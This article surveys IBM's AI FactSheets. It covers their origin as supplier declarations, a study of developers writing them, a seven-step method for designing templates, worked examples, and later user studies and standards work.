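# AI FactSheets after 2019: Aleksandra Mojsilović and colleagues' methodology, user studies and IBM's governance software

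## What a FactSheet is and why developers found it hard to write one

A FactSheet is a collection of facts about how an artificial intelligence (AI) model or service was developed and tested, where it was deployed and what people use it for. A fact may be a number, such as the model's accuracy on a test set, or a sentence, such as a warning about tasks the model does not suit. The idea came from IBM Research and was one of several proposals from 2018 and 2019 to make the documentation of AI systems more consistent.

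Aleksandra Mojsilović, an electrical engineer by training, was one of the proposal's thirteen authors and presented it to the public in a blog post. When VentureBeat covered it in August 2018, she was head of AI foundations at IBM Research and co-director of IBM's Science for Social Good programme. She had joined the laboratory in 2000 and was an IBM Fellow, according to her author biography on The Next Web. In the blog post, she compared FactSheets to nutrition labels on food. She also expected them to help the companies that published them, much as an Energy Star rating for low power use helps an appliance maker. Over the next two years she co-wrote a study of developers who tried to fill in FactSheets, and then a method for designing them.

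### The proposal

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier gives written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets a standard or technical regulation. Firms in telecommunications and transport use such declarations. They are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself, whereas mandatory certification requires tests by a third party. In a FactSheet, the supplier of an AI service reports on its purpose, basic performance, safety, security against attack, and lineage. Safety includes fairness, explainability and how well the service copes when incoming data drift away from the training data. Lineage is the record of which data, settings and versions produced the service.

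Arnold and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the analogy. A declaration of conformity states that a product meets a standard, but in 2018 there were no agreed tests for AI services. Suppliers chose their own accuracy measures and test conditions, and could choose ones that made the product look good. Arnold and colleagues wanted standards bodies, suppliers, customers and civil society groups to settle those tests over time. Until then, a FactSheet could only describe what the supplier had done.

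They also wanted FactSheets to start as a voluntary practice, partly because nobody yet knew which items belonged in one and partly to leave suppliers room to innovate. They expected market pressure to spread the practice, because customers who cannot judge the quality of an AI service would favour suppliers who disclosed more, and competitors would follow. Third-party certification might come later, probably only for the highest-stakes applications. The proposal also cites the opposing view that voluntary schemes should not stand in the way of legislation.

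Other researchers had by then proposed documents for the components of an AI system. A datasheet, as Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, describes a dataset's origin, possible biases and suitable uses. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed after the first version of the FactSheets paper, describes one trained model and its performance under a range of conditions. A FactSheet describes the finished service that a customer's software calls, which can contain many models. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may chain together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. Even if every model had a card and every dataset had a datasheet, the customer would still not know how well the whole service performs. Arnold and colleagues add that safe components can make up an unsafe system, and that the developers who buy a service often lack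 the data science expertise of the team that built it.

The distinction between the documents has since become less clear. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), by Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues including Mojsilović, applies FactSheets to standalone models as well as to services. They stress that a FactSheet covers the model's whole life, draws on contributions from several people and varies with its reader.

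### Who holds the facts

The AI lifecycle is the stages a model passes through, from the first business request to monitoring in use. Richards and colleagues describe a typical lifecycle with four roles. A business owner requests a model and specifies its purpose, how to measure its success and any constraints, such as a limit on bias. A data scientist selects and transforms the data, tries different algorithms and settings, and produces a candidate model. A model validator, who did not build the model, tests it independently, often on different data, and decides whether to approve it. An AI operations engineer then deploys the model, monitors its performance and alerts others if it declines. Work often returns to an earlier stage, for instance when the operations engineer sends a failing model back to the data scientist.

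Several people each hold part of what a FactSheet's reader might want to know. Richards and colleagues distinguish fact producers, who supply entries, from fact consumers, who use them to do a job. Most people in the lifecycle are both. For example, the data scientist relies on facts from whoever assembled the training data and supplies facts to the validator.

In 2018 the FactSheet was a document for customers outside the company. With these roles, it also served colleagues inside the company, who might use it to check that a team had followed procedure. This matters for claims about transparency because an internal record informs outsiders only if somebody releases it.

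### The study of developers

The 2018 proposal illustrated its questions with sample FactSheets for two fictitious services, one that verifies fingerprints and one that finds trending topics on social media. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and five colleagues, including Mojsilović, investigated whether a working developer could fill in such a document for a real model. They knew of no developers who routinely used any of the newly proposed documents, and of no published work on what developers needed from them.

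The researchers began by interviewing six data scientists, with four months to twenty years of experience in their current role, about where a FactSheet might help. One had inherited a model that performed poorly on new test data and wanted to know how it had been built. Another could not access a model's original training data and wanted at least to compare its distribution with that of the new data. A machine learning intern wrote long reports to justify choosing one model over others, and a data scientist had to explain performance to a manager with no background in statistics. The other two wanted the FactSheet in the tools they worked with, one next to the code that built the model and the other in the testing software.

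Next, the researchers recruited nine developers of AI models or services. Each received a sample FactSheet of 39 questions and answers, adapted from the 2018 proposal, and then wrote one for a model of their own. They wrote for an imagined visitor to a model marketplace, a catalogue where people search for, compare and choose models. Developers could add or drop questions. Six returned for a second round, a one-hour session with one of the researchers that used a list of only ten questions on topics such as purpose, data and known weaknesses. Afterwards the researcher went through the answers with each developer and asked why they had answered that way. The paper also draws on less structured conversations with more than a dozen people who specify, build, test, deploy or monitor AI systems, and on reactions to prototype designs.

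The study was small, and Hind and colleagues were asking coworkers about their own idea. All nine developers worked for the same larger organisation as the researchers, and three of the six interviewees came from its research and development arm. Every developer saw value in FactSheets, as did every interviewee except the most senior, who had settled habits. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of demand elsewhere. Hind and colleagues report no completion times and mostly write "some" or "several" instead of giving counts, so the study cannot show how common any one difficulty is. Nobody in the study used the finished FactSheets to choose or validate a model.

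The reported difficulties are more credible than the praise because these developers were describing models they had built themselves, for colleagues who wanted the exercise to succeed. In the second round, they also had an hour of help from one author. Developers without those advantages would probably find the task at least as hard.

### What made the facts hard to write

Some developers could no longer remember how they had transformed the training data or which settings they had tried on the way to the final model. In one case, a data scientist had reduced a dataset of 1,000 rows and 25 columns to 12 columns. Although the dataset was tiny and the data scientist was still available to ask, reconstructing the transformations took several hours over two days, until someone found the Python notebook containing the code. With a larger dataset, or after the data scientist had left, the history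 might have been lost for good.

Most developers assumed that bias would not be a problem for their model, even where further questioning by the researchers showed that it could be, and they wrote that the question did not apply. Hind and colleagues attributed this largely to AI developers not knowing how bias might show up in their own work. Knowing the standard bias metrics may not be enough either. A developer might report only that the training data contain no protected variables, such as race or gender, although other variables can be correlated with the missing ones, as postcode can be with ethnicity. "Not applicable" is worse than a blank for the reader of a FactSheet, who can't tell whether the developer investigated bias and ruled it out or never thought about it.

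Participants gave thin answers partly from ignorance and partly because they were uneasy about recording anything that might reflect badly on the origin of their data, their testing or the fairness of their model. Several also pointed out that details of data and models may be proprietary, and did not know how much they could reveal without helping a competitor. The 2018 proposal had already offered a compromise on proprietary details, though it left suppliers to decide what counted as a secret. The supplier of a commercial service that detects insurance fraud could keep its algorithm secret if it named the general class of algorithm and supplied sample outputs with explanations.

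Developers also struggled because they did not know who would read a FactSheet. They reported that they could not tell what a stranger browsing a catalogue would need to know, and they left out points that seemed obvious to them because they knew the model well. A tester and a regulator would want different facts at different levels of difficulty. Hind and colleagues found two settings where this problem largely disappeared because the writers knew their readers in advance. In human resources, a team that updated models for staff retention and salary recommendations every year answered to a known group of reviewers from particular business units and countries. In financial services, dedicated teams wrote documentation of around 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they knew.

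Many participants wanted to set FactSheets side by side, and three of the six interviewees listed comparing models among their uses. Comparison requires different people to record the same thing in the same way, but developers followed the conventions of their own fields. The developer of a translation model, for example, considered it important to report a BLEU score, which translation researchers use to compare their systems. The score helps a reader rank two translation models but is useless for most other purposes. Fairness and robustness are even harder to compare, because researchers have many defensible ways to measure each.

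A good part of the appeal of FactSheets was the hope that software would write them. Arnold and colleagues had imagined automating nearly the entire document, but the later study supports a more modest expectation. Many platforms can compute common accuracy measures automatically, and a tool that logged each data transformation would have saved those two days of searching. No tool can determine what a model is for, or list the situations in which nobody should use it. Only a person who knows the system and its setting can answer the questions Hind and colleagues cite from a European Commission expert group's checklist, such as whether the system might interfere with its users' decisions in unintended ways and whether its makers have guarded against over-reliance on it.

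The developers welcomed the cut from 39 questions to ten but still found the work difficult and slow. Much of the effort evidently goes into working out answers, so dropping the easy questions doesn't remove it.

### Collecting, writing and reporting

Hind and colleagues turned these observations into recommendations for a system they did not build or test. The recommendations are therefore design proposals, and some are better grounded than others.

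The aim of collection is to record each fact when it arises. Facts come up in many tools, from business planning software to the data scientist's notebook to risk management systems, and most go unrecorded or end up in systems that do not connect. The authors preferred an open programming interface through which any tool could register a model, post facts about it and retrieve them later. A single company-wide platform could also collect everything, but it would dictate which tools people use, and they doubted that organisations would accept that. Facts posted through the interface would accumulate in a shared store, the FactSheet Repository. A training program might post an accuracy score automatically, while a business owner typed two lines about intended use into a different program. This would keep facts from being forgotten, provided that people enter the ones that are not posted automatically.

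Difficulties in writing the answers need other remedies. Designers should test and reword questions that confuse people. If people understand a question but answer it badly, hints and examples of good answers may help. When developers keep marking a question about bias as not applicable, the authors suggest that a software wizard could lead them step by step through the relevant considerations. Shared formats for particular industries would make FactSheets easier to compare, and an organisation could also restrict the metrics that its development software offers. The authors also raise the idea of a FactSheet Policy, a set of rules in the repository that controls which facts the organisation collects during development. These measures address misunderstanding and inconsistency, but they do much less about a developer's reluctance to write down something embarrassing.

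Reporting is the assembly of stored facts into a document for a particular reader. The paper proposes FactSheet Templates, each of which sets the content and layout for one type of reader. A test team could skip the training details. A compliance officer might not need the model's internal structure but would need to see that certain tests were done. Tags on individual facts would mark who may see them, so that the system could withhold proprietary details from readers without permission. The researchers also found a case where different readers needed the same fact at different levels of detail. Nobody wanted to write it several times, and the paper suggests splitting such a fact into separately retrievable parts or summarising it automatically.

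Selective views of this kind make a FactSheet more useful to each reader, but two people can then hold different FactSheets for the same model, and an outsider sees only what the template and the tags allow. The authors also raise the question of whether anyone should believe facts that a company reports about itself, and they leave it open.

### One FactSheet for each version

Hind and colleagues describe a FactSheet as "write once", meaning that developers who update a model create a new FactSheet and leave the old one unchanged. The rule goes back to the 2018 proposal, under which a supplier may add further test results to an existing FactSheet but may not remove earlier ones. Any change to the service itself requires a new version.

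If a bank retrains its credit model in June and a customer disputes a refusal from March, this rule means that the March FactSheet still shows the data, settings and test results of the model used for the decision. An auditor can also compare the two versions to see whether accuracy fell for some group of applicants. If the bank had edited a single document in place, the June figures would have overwritten this evidence. The ban on removal also prevents a supplier from recording ten runs of a test and then deleting all but the best, though it cannot stop a supplier from leaving out a bad result in the first place.

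The rule creates more documentation. One of the 39 sample questions is whether the system changes its behaviour in response to newly ingested data. For a service that does so continually, the rule, read literally, would require a new FactSheet at every update, because Hind and colleagues set no threshold for how large a change has to be. Developers who struggled with ten questions are unlikely to answer them afresh after each retraining, so in practice the rule depends on tools that fill in the new measurements and carry over the written answers. Someone then has to check that those answers are still true of the new model.

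## The seven-step method for designing a FactSheet

Developers in the 2019 study struggled to write for readers they could not picture. In June 2020, five of that study's seven authors, including Richards and Mojsilović, published a method for finding out what those readers need before anyone starts writing. They based it on their experience creating FactSheets for nearly two dozen models and services, in fields including translation, object detection, weather forecasting, crop yields and building energy use. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues revised the method in *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2021), keeping the seven steps and nearly all the questions.

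The method applies user-centred design to FactSheet Templates, so designers study the people who will use a template and try out drafts on them. An organisation's FactSheets Team leads the design and runs the process of filling in the templates. Richards and colleagues explain the steps through two invented co-workers. Priya is a data scientist who has built a model, and Carmen is a model validator who will judge its quality, simplicity and potential risk. For a first attempt, Richards and colleagues consider a 30-minute conversation with one person per role to be enough.

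### Readers first, then writers

In step 1, the FactSheets Team interviews Carmen to find out what information she needs. The most important of the fifteen suggested questions are what she does now, what decisions she will base on the FactSheet and which facts matter most to her. Others cover how much she knows about data science, the model's algorithm and the problem the model addresses. A validator may be an expert in statistics but know nothing about farming, and would then need help understanding a crop model's inputs and error figures. The team also asks whether Carmen knows about the relevant risks, possible harms and regulations.

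The method starts with consumers because a FactSheet has no purpose unless somebody uses it. Knowing what Carmen has to decide also helps the team choose which facts to include. A team that began with Priya would probably collect whatever she found easy to record or whatever her field usually reports. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that Carmen may not be able to list her needs on request, so the questions start with the job she already does.

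In step 2, the team asks Priya what she could record, and separates the facts that software can generate from those that only a person can supply. The authors advise asking about a particular model, such as her most recent or most difficult one, because general questions draw vaguer answers. The team asks what she did while building it that nobody else knows about, and what she knows about the model or its field that others might not find obvious. They also ask whether she knows Carmen and whether the two have ever discussed what Carmen needs.

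### From a draft to a tested FactSheet

Step 3 turns these two sets of notes into a first template. The FactSheets Team groups the questions into categories whose names make sense to the reader. Carmen, for example, might want all the accuracy figures under "Model Performance", and both the model's sensitivity to drift and how representative the training data are under "Potential Sources of Error". The questions must be clear enough for Priya to give short, relevant answers. For each question, the team decides whether a tool or a person will answer it and whether to provide a hint or a sample answer. It also considers legal limits on disclosure and whether readers need another format, such as a one-page table or slides.

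In step 4, the team fills in the template itself, with help from someone who knows the model. This can expose jargon that Carmen would not understand, or missing information she needs to make her decision, so the team can improve the template before taking up other people's time.

The real fact producers take over in step 5. The business owner enters the model's purpose, Priya describes how she developed and tested it, and the validator and operations engineer cover their own stages. Richards and colleagues found that this step takes many rounds, and whole sections may grow, shrink or disappear along the way. The result should be a FactSheet for an actual model that is complete enough to be worth evaluating.

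In step 6, Carmen goes through that FactSheet item by item while imagining that she is using it for her work. She first evaluates the content. She identifies what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, explains why, and ranks all the information by importance, including the missing items. She then evaluates the presentation, considering whether each item appears in a form she expects, whether the interactive parts help and whether another format would work better. She can draw an alternative. If several roles will use the same FactSheet, the team evaluates it with each role separately.

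The two parts are separate because missing information and poor layout need different fixes. If Carmen can't find error rates for older applicants because nobody measured them, Priya has to run a test. If the rates are there but hard to find in a long table, the team only has to change the layout. The team couldn't tell which problem it had by asking only whether the FactSheet is useful.

In Step 6, Carmen still imagines doing her job with the FactSheet and gives her opinion of it, but nobody checks whether it improves her decisions. A harder test would give validators a model with a known flaw and see whether the FactSheet helped them find it.

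In step 7, the FactSheets Team repeats the process for other readers, such as regulators, external review boards, sales staff or users of the finished service. It also revises existing templates as the organisation's models and business change. Richards and colleagues concede that all this takes longer than having one person write a template alone. They argue that the quicker route creates more work later, because people repeatedly request missing information and build tests on wrong assumptions, but they don't quantify the saving.

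### Ten questions for a model catalogue

The paper's worked example is a template for the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's catalogue of open-source models. It is intended for software developers looking for a model to build into a larger service. The table gives the ten questions, shortened, and the answers for the Object Detector, a model that finds and labels objects in images.

| Question | Answer for the Object Detector |
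|---|---|
| 1. What is the model for? | Detecting objects of 80 kinds, such as people, bicycles and cars, and drawing a box around each |
| 2. What domain is it for? | Computer vision |
| 3. What are the training data? | COCO, a public collection of labelled images, in a version from 2015 |
| 4. What kind of model is it? | SSD MobileNet V1, a neural network, with links to technical descriptions |
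| 5. What are the inputs and outputs? | Input: an image and a minimum confidence level. Output: a label, a probability and box coordinates for each object |
| 6. How does it perform on accuracy, bias, robustness and domain shift? | Accuracy of 21 mAP; poor robustness; a warning about gender bias; no test of domain shift |
| 7. What are the test data? | Part of the COCO validation set |
| 8. When does it do well? | On well-lit, sharp images similar to the training data |
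| 9. When does it do poorly? | On dim or blurred images, partly cut-off objects and kinds of object absent from the training data |
| 10. Can a user get an explanation of its decisions? | No |

A developer would start with questions 1, 2, 8 and 9 to see whether the model suits the planned service. Question 3 matters to someone who may have to retrain the model, and the answer to question 5 shows how much work it would take to connect the model to other software.

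The FactSheet reports accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which reflects both whether the model names objects correctly and whether it puts the boxes in the right place. It explains that simple accuracy would mislead because some kinds of object are much more common than others. The model scores 21 out of 100, but the FactSheet gives no scores for other detectors, so a developer new to the field cannot tell whether 21 is good. The FactSheet also reports a speed of 30 milliseconds per image on a particular graphics card.

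Robustness takes up more than half of the FactSheet's ten pages. The testers took 100 images, added noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity, and compared the model's output before and after. They measured whether the number of detected objects stayed the same, how far the sets of labels overlapped, and how far the boxed areas overlapped. The best score on each measure is 1. In one example, the model found a person and a teddy bear in the original image but a person and a dog in the distorted one. It scored 1 for the number of objects, 0.33 for labels, because the two images shared one label out of three, and 0.94 for boxed areas.

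Even at the mildest level, random noise and several kinds of blur cut the stability of the output to about 50%. The FactSheet describes the performance on noisy data as "quite poor". Its stability measures compare the model's output with its own earlier output, so a wrong label that doesn't change counts as stable.

The testers also tried adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters pixels so that the model misses or mislabels an object. They had time for only a single-step attack and no access to the model's internal calculations. The model still proved "not very robust", and they expected stronger attacks to do more damage. Richards and colleagues thank three people for this analysis, and a team without such specialists would probably have much less to report.

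The answers to the rest of question 6 are less detailed. On bias, the FactSheet cites an outside study of gender errors in image captioning that used the same training data, and adds that nobody has fully evaluated other kinds of bias. On domain shift, meaning a change in the kind of data the model receives, it states only that no evaluation took place. Its only guidance on how the model will perform over time is a general warning that unfamiliar inputs give poor results, although Richards and colleagues claim that it lets a developer assess this. Admitting that no evaluation took place is still more useful than writing "not applicable", as many developers did about bias in 2019, because the reader knows which test to run.

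Richards and colleagues present the template as a product of their method, but its ten questions nearly match the ten that Hind and colleagues had used in their second round of developer sessions. The later version moves the question about explanations to the end and drops an invitation to add other metrics. Hind and colleagues had picked the questions because they kept recurring in the developers' first round. The list therefore came from fact producers, although the method begins with consumers. Interviews with catalogue users may have confirmed it later, but Richards and colleagues do not describe any or say what changed as a result. The example shows what a finished template looks like, but it is weak evidence that the seven steps lead to a better one.

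### The same model before an ethics board

Richards and colleagues then imagine that a developer builds the Object Detector into a city's damage-reporting service. Residents send in photos from their phones. The service finds the objects in each photo, classifies the damage (for example, as graffiti, broken glass or an open hydrant) and uses the phone's location to send the right repair crew. The city's AI Ethics Review Board has to decide whether deploying the service is appropriate.

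The board needs a different template, of which the paper gives eight questions. They concern the whole service, and only some of them overlap with the catalogue's:

- what the service does
- the training data, including their distribution
- the test data, including their distribution
- the classes of model in the service
- how the service handles data
- how it complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law
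- which inputs it handles poorly
- all possible issues of bias and fairness

The board can place the service on a general risk scale if it knows the class of model, so it does not need the details of the network's design. It needs far more information about privacy than a catalogue user does, because a photo could probably be traced to the phone's owner. Details about the test data matter because untrained residents will take photos in bad light and at odd angles, which standard test images may not cover.

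Fairness is a less obvious problem because the service makes no decisions about individuals. If the model performs poorly on photos of crowded streets, the city may schedule more repairs in less crowded, affluent areas. Developers must answer the template's question about bias even when the training data contain no protected attributes, which Hind and colleagues had expected them to offer as an excuse. The paper contains no completed FactSheet for the board, so the example shows how needs differ but does not test whether these questions would meet them.

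A group of local governments later took a different approach. San José had found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use, and in November 2023 it convened about 50 public agencies in what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. In March 2024, the coalition published its own form for vendors, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. According to a footnote in the form, IBM's FactSheets website "heavily inspired" the template.

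The form keeps almost all the headings of IBM's catalogue template. It adds questions about updates, local regulations and whether the vendor obtained its training data legally, followed by a questionnaire on matters such as human override, independent studies of bias and access for people with disabilities. A later version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, also requires vendors to list the data protection frameworks they follow. These additions support the view that public agencies need facts that catalogue users do not. But the two groups' needs overlap a good deal, since the agencies could start from the developers' template and extend it.

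### Does one size fit all?

Richards and colleagues conclude from their two dozen cases that "one size does not fit all". A regulated firm may need a very long FactSheet, while a start-up selling a small component may need to list little more than the component's purpose, inputs and outputs. Their conclusion is convincing for detailed records that serve every role in the AI lifecycle.

The seven-step method is less suited to comparison, which many participants in the 2019 study wanted. Suppose one supplier's template covers error rates for each age group and another's covers only overall accuracy. A buyer couldn't use the FactSheets to compare the two models on fairness to older people, even if each FactSheet served the supplier's own validator well. None of the seven steps involves checking the template against those of other organisations.

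Mojsilović and colleagues reply that standards will eventually emerge and be useful for some purposes, as nutrition labels are. They limit their claim to documents more detailed than such short labels. This allows a compromise in which every FactSheet has the same short core and each organisation adds sections for its own readers. The catalogue and ethics board templates already share several topics, including purpose, training data, test data and known weaknesses.

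Shared questions alone would not make FactSheets comparable, though. The sample answers in the coalition's first form come from IBM's FactSheet for an audio classifier and list its mean average precision as 0.357, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Object Detector's score of 21 is on a scale from 0 to 100. The testers also used different adversarial attacks on the two models. Nobody would have to choose between these two models, but the same discrepancies could easily arise between two that do the same job.

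Vendors' answers to the coalition's form show the same difficulty. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms, all with the same 23 questions. In 21 forms the vendor reported no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a metric without giving a number. No vendor reported results on a public dataset. One gave a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time as its measure of performance, which may interest a buyer but gives no information about errors. The forms were voluntary and often public, and vendors worried about helping competitors, so internal FactSheets might contain fuller answers. Even so, a common template made these systems little easier to compare. Comparison also depends on agreed metrics and test data, and on suppliers willing to report the results.

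The standards that the authors expected are still at an early stage. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first public draft of templates for public-facing AI documentation and invited comments until 16 September. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reports that NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards organisation, which could develop it into a voluntary standard. NIST had asked reviewers of its *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier stage of the same project, how to balance detail against flexibility and which parts of the templates to require.

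### Involving the people a model affects

The 2021 revision makes more modest claims than the original. In 2020 the authors wrote that the method "will accelerate" the adoption of AI documentation, and a year later that it "may help foster" the creation of such documentation. They left out the Object Detector and ethics board examples and referred readers to the earlier paper. Kush Varshney, who had worked on the 2019 study, joined as an author.

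The revision also gives more attention to FactSheet consumers outside the organisation. Carmen works inside the AI lifecycle, but the revision adds that a consumer could be a loan officer who uses a model's output, an applicant whose loan depends on it, or a regulator. It states that the same method would apply to all of them.

In a new paragraph, Richards and colleagues recommend participatory design, in which the communities a model affects help design the template. They argue that people who have experienced marginalisation are better placed to spot potential harms, and that a template made with their help will be more comprehensive. In the damage-reporting example, a resident might point out that neighbours without smartphones cannot report damage, a problem that testing the detector on photographs would not reveal.

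No step requires any of this. The paragraph appears under further guidance, after the seven steps, and the lists of participants for each step do not mention affected communities. An organisation could follow the whole method while interviewing only its own staff. The authors also give no advice on how to recruit residents or patients, or on what to do when they want a fact disclosed and the company does not. Elsewhere in the paper, they count "a broad range of perspectives" among the method's safeguards against harm, but that breadth depends on whom the FactSheets Team invites.

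## Tests of whether the method produces better documentation

IBM's researchers published the seven steps in 2020 with sample templates but no test of whether the steps lead to better FactSheets. Two later IBM studies provide some evidence. Mojsilović is not an author of either, but her colleagues David Piorkowski and John Richards, who had helped devise the method, worked on both.

### Nine ways to judge a fact

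Testing whether a method improves documentation requires a measure of documentation quality. Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020), in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, proposed nine dimensions of quality, drawing on research into software documentation and on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being relevant and avoiding ambiguity. The table lists the dimensions and how many of the study's 35 raters considered each one useful.

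| Dimension | What the rater judges | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether any necessary information is missing | 28 |
| Supporting evidence | Whether claims that need evidence have enough of it | 27 |
| Clarity | Whether anything is ambiguous or incomprehensible | 26 |
| Relevance | Whether the fact answers the question it belongs to | 26 |
| Conciseness | Whether it contains anything superfluous | 26 |
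| Representation | Whether the format (text, graph, table) suits the content | 24 |
| Navigability | Whether a reader can easily find a particular item | 21 |
| Vocabulary choice | Whether the words suit the intended reader | 20 |
| Structure | Whether the information follows a logical order | 19 |

The raters worked at a large information technology company and had at least a year's experience in data science. Each rated three to five facts from one of six FactSheets that IBM had published as examples, on models such as a breast cancer detector and a weather forecaster. The facts covered the model's purpose, design, training data and measured performance, and the conditions in which it performs poorly. Raters graded each dimension on a four-point scale from "very poor" to "very good", with no neutral option, or marked it as not applicable. The researchers converted the grades to scores between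 −2 and 2, so a negative average means that raters leaned towards "poor".

The 125 rated facts that Piorkowski and colleagues report are 125 evaluations of 30 different facts. Most facts had between three and seven raters. One FactSheet had so few raters that the researchers left out its averages.

Only 14 of the 225 averages for the other five FactSheets were negative, and eight of those were for descriptions of the conditions in which a model performs poorly. In all five, this description scored lower on completeness than any other fact. The one for a text sentiment classifier averaged −1.0 on completeness and −1.4 on supporting evidence. The description of the Object Detector's training data scored at least 1.5 on every dimension.

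A single average from three to six raters means little, especially as they sometimes disagreed sharply, but the same weakness appeared in all five FactSheets, which IBM had published as examples for others to follow. The weakness is serious because people deciding whether to use a model need to know where it fails.

None of the nine dimensions measures whether a fact is true, so a false statement with a plausible source could score well on all of them. Fourteen raters suggested additions, including correctness and "faithfulness", meaning whether the reader can trust the information.

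### An experiment with 19 writers

For the second part of the study, 19 developers who had recently finished a model each had 20 minutes to write one section of a FactSheet about it. The researchers assigned the section at random from the same five topics. Seven developers wrote unaided. Six had an extra ten minutes beforehand to read IBM's example FactSheets. The other six spent the extra ten minutes on four questions from the seven-step method:

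- What is the most important information for this section?
- What will the reader be asking for?
- Which unfamiliar terms will need a definition?
- What do you know about the model or its field that others may not find obvious?

All 19 received a profile of their reader, again called Carmen. This Carmen had a technical background and six months' experience in data science. She understood basic models such as decision trees but had never worked with neural networks.

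Three people with experience of writing AI documentation, one of them an author of the study, rated the sections on the nine dimensions. Each pair of raters agreed on 69 to 76% of their judgements. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking their scores, showed no significant difference between the three groups on any dimension. Some signs suggested that the developers who answered the four questions wrote worse sections than the others.

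The raters' comments show what went wrong in individual sections. One developer described a blackjack-playing program in reinforcement learning terms that Carmen could not have followed. Another began a section on the model's purpose well but then drifted into details of its training.

The result is weak evidence against the method. With only six or seven writers in each group, the researchers could have detected only a very large difference, and the writers were describing different kinds of model under different headings. The unaided group also had Carmen's profile, which gave it some of the help that the method offers. Most importantly, nobody spoke to a real consumer, although step 1 requires it. Developers had to guess what she needed, which had already proved difficult in the 2019 study. The experiment does cast doubt on the shortcut of giving developers a few questions about the reader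 and expecting better writing.

### A trial in a healthcare organisation

A more realistic test took place in another part of IBM, where a healthcare AI organisation was piloting the method. In *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind followed its work on four models over three months. One was a set of models that the researchers counted as one. It helped fraud and waste investigators find relevant passages in the insurance policy of Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. The other three predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay, identified possible complications of surgery, and picked out groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did.

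The researchers interviewed 16 people, including ten consumers and six people who had designed and filled in the FactSheets. One of the six was interviewed about two models, which brought the total to 17 interviews. Nobody on the FactSheet teams had training in user-centred design. The teams finished FactSheets for the fraud and mortality models but had only drafts for the other two, so seven consumers assessed the fraud FactSheet and three assessed the mortality one.

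The team members gave these answers about the method, with the person who worked on two models answering twice:

| Did the method help to ... | Yes | No | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| make documentation more consistent? | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| evaluate how useful the documentation was? | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| identify new documentation needs? | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| make it easier to create useful documentation? | 4 | 2 | 1 |
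| improve documentation practices? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| identify new consumers? | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Respondents were least positive about whether the method helped them find new consumers, although the method starts with consumers. The only two positive answers came from the fraud team, which used the method first. Later teams began with the fraud team's template and may have had less reason to look for other readers. The documentation needs that teams discovered included the model's maturity, regulatory requirements and the technology needed to run the model.

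A data scientist on the fraud team tried to save time by skipping step 1. He filled in a FactSheet based on an example from IBM's website, then asked consumers for feedback. Much of the content was wrong for them, and the team "went back and rewrote quite a lot". Other team members then decided to speak to consumers first. Three of the six considered step 1 the most important.

The episode is the closest the study comes to comparing work with and without a step of the method. It is one person's recollection, and teams that followed step 1 also revised their drafts. Still, he was describing his own mistake, and the method's designers had predicted the consequence he reported.

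The teams did change other parts of the procedure. They asked each consumer for comments as soon as they had enough material for that person's role, without waiting for a complete FactSheet. They also found it useful to fill in a first version before consulting consumers, who could then criticise actual content instead of an empty form.

### What the consumers liked and still missed

Consumers rated their agreement with seven statements about the FactSheets on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements covered completeness, evidence, vocabulary, understandability, layout, representation and organisation. Piorkowski and colleagues report high ratings on all seven. No statement covered conciseness or relevance, two of the earlier dimensions, so consumers could not directly mark down a FactSheet for padding.

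Nine of the ten consumers preferred the FactSheet to the documentation they had used before. The tenth saw no advantage in it over the existing documents. She worked with customers and already knew the mortality model, which was in its 21st version.

Seven consumers still found information missing, and what they wanted depended on their jobs:

- The product manager wanted to know who already used the model and what it cost, and asked for links to demonstrations and sales material.
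- The person responsible for regulatory matters wanted known risks, the steps taken to reduce them and the costs and benefits of deployment.
- The business analyst wanted to know which scores were good or bad.
- One customer-facing employee asked for the same guidance and for an explanation of how the scores related to the business problem. The other wanted results for particular customers.
- The researcher wanted more about the sources, cleaning and limitations of the data, and definitions of bias and explainability.
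- The data scientist wanted past evaluations, customer feedback and ideas for improving the model.

The domain expert, the consultant and the database administrator found nothing missing. Piorkowski and colleagues treat the variety of requests as further evidence that one template can't suit everyone. That is reasonable, but the requests also show that the method missed needs it was designed to find. Teams averaged only two rounds with consumers. The researchers also suggest that teams may have left out some facts to keep the FactSheets short, or that the interview may have made people think of new gaps.

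Some of the gaps were similar to earlier ones. The Object Detector's FactSheet also leaves unclear which scores are good, and the request for known risks is similar to a weakness in the 2020 ratings, where descriptions of poor conditions were thin.

Consumers most valued having the facts in one place. The consultant could copy an approved description into a document for a client. The person in the regulatory role expected to learn in advance what would otherwise take three meetings with five or six people to find out. Others no longer had to hunt for old spreadsheets or colleagues who had left.

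These benefits may have little to do with the seven steps, since any well-maintained document that replaced scattered, conflicting files could have brought them. The study had no comparison group, such as a team that wrote a single document for a similar model without the method, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of combining the files into one document.

All three researchers had helped devise the method they were evaluating, which is another reason to be cautious about the praise. They revised the paper in March 2024, leaving the figures unchanged but making clear that the participants worked for the researchers' own company, that the data rely on what people remembered, and that the study concerns documentation for internal use.

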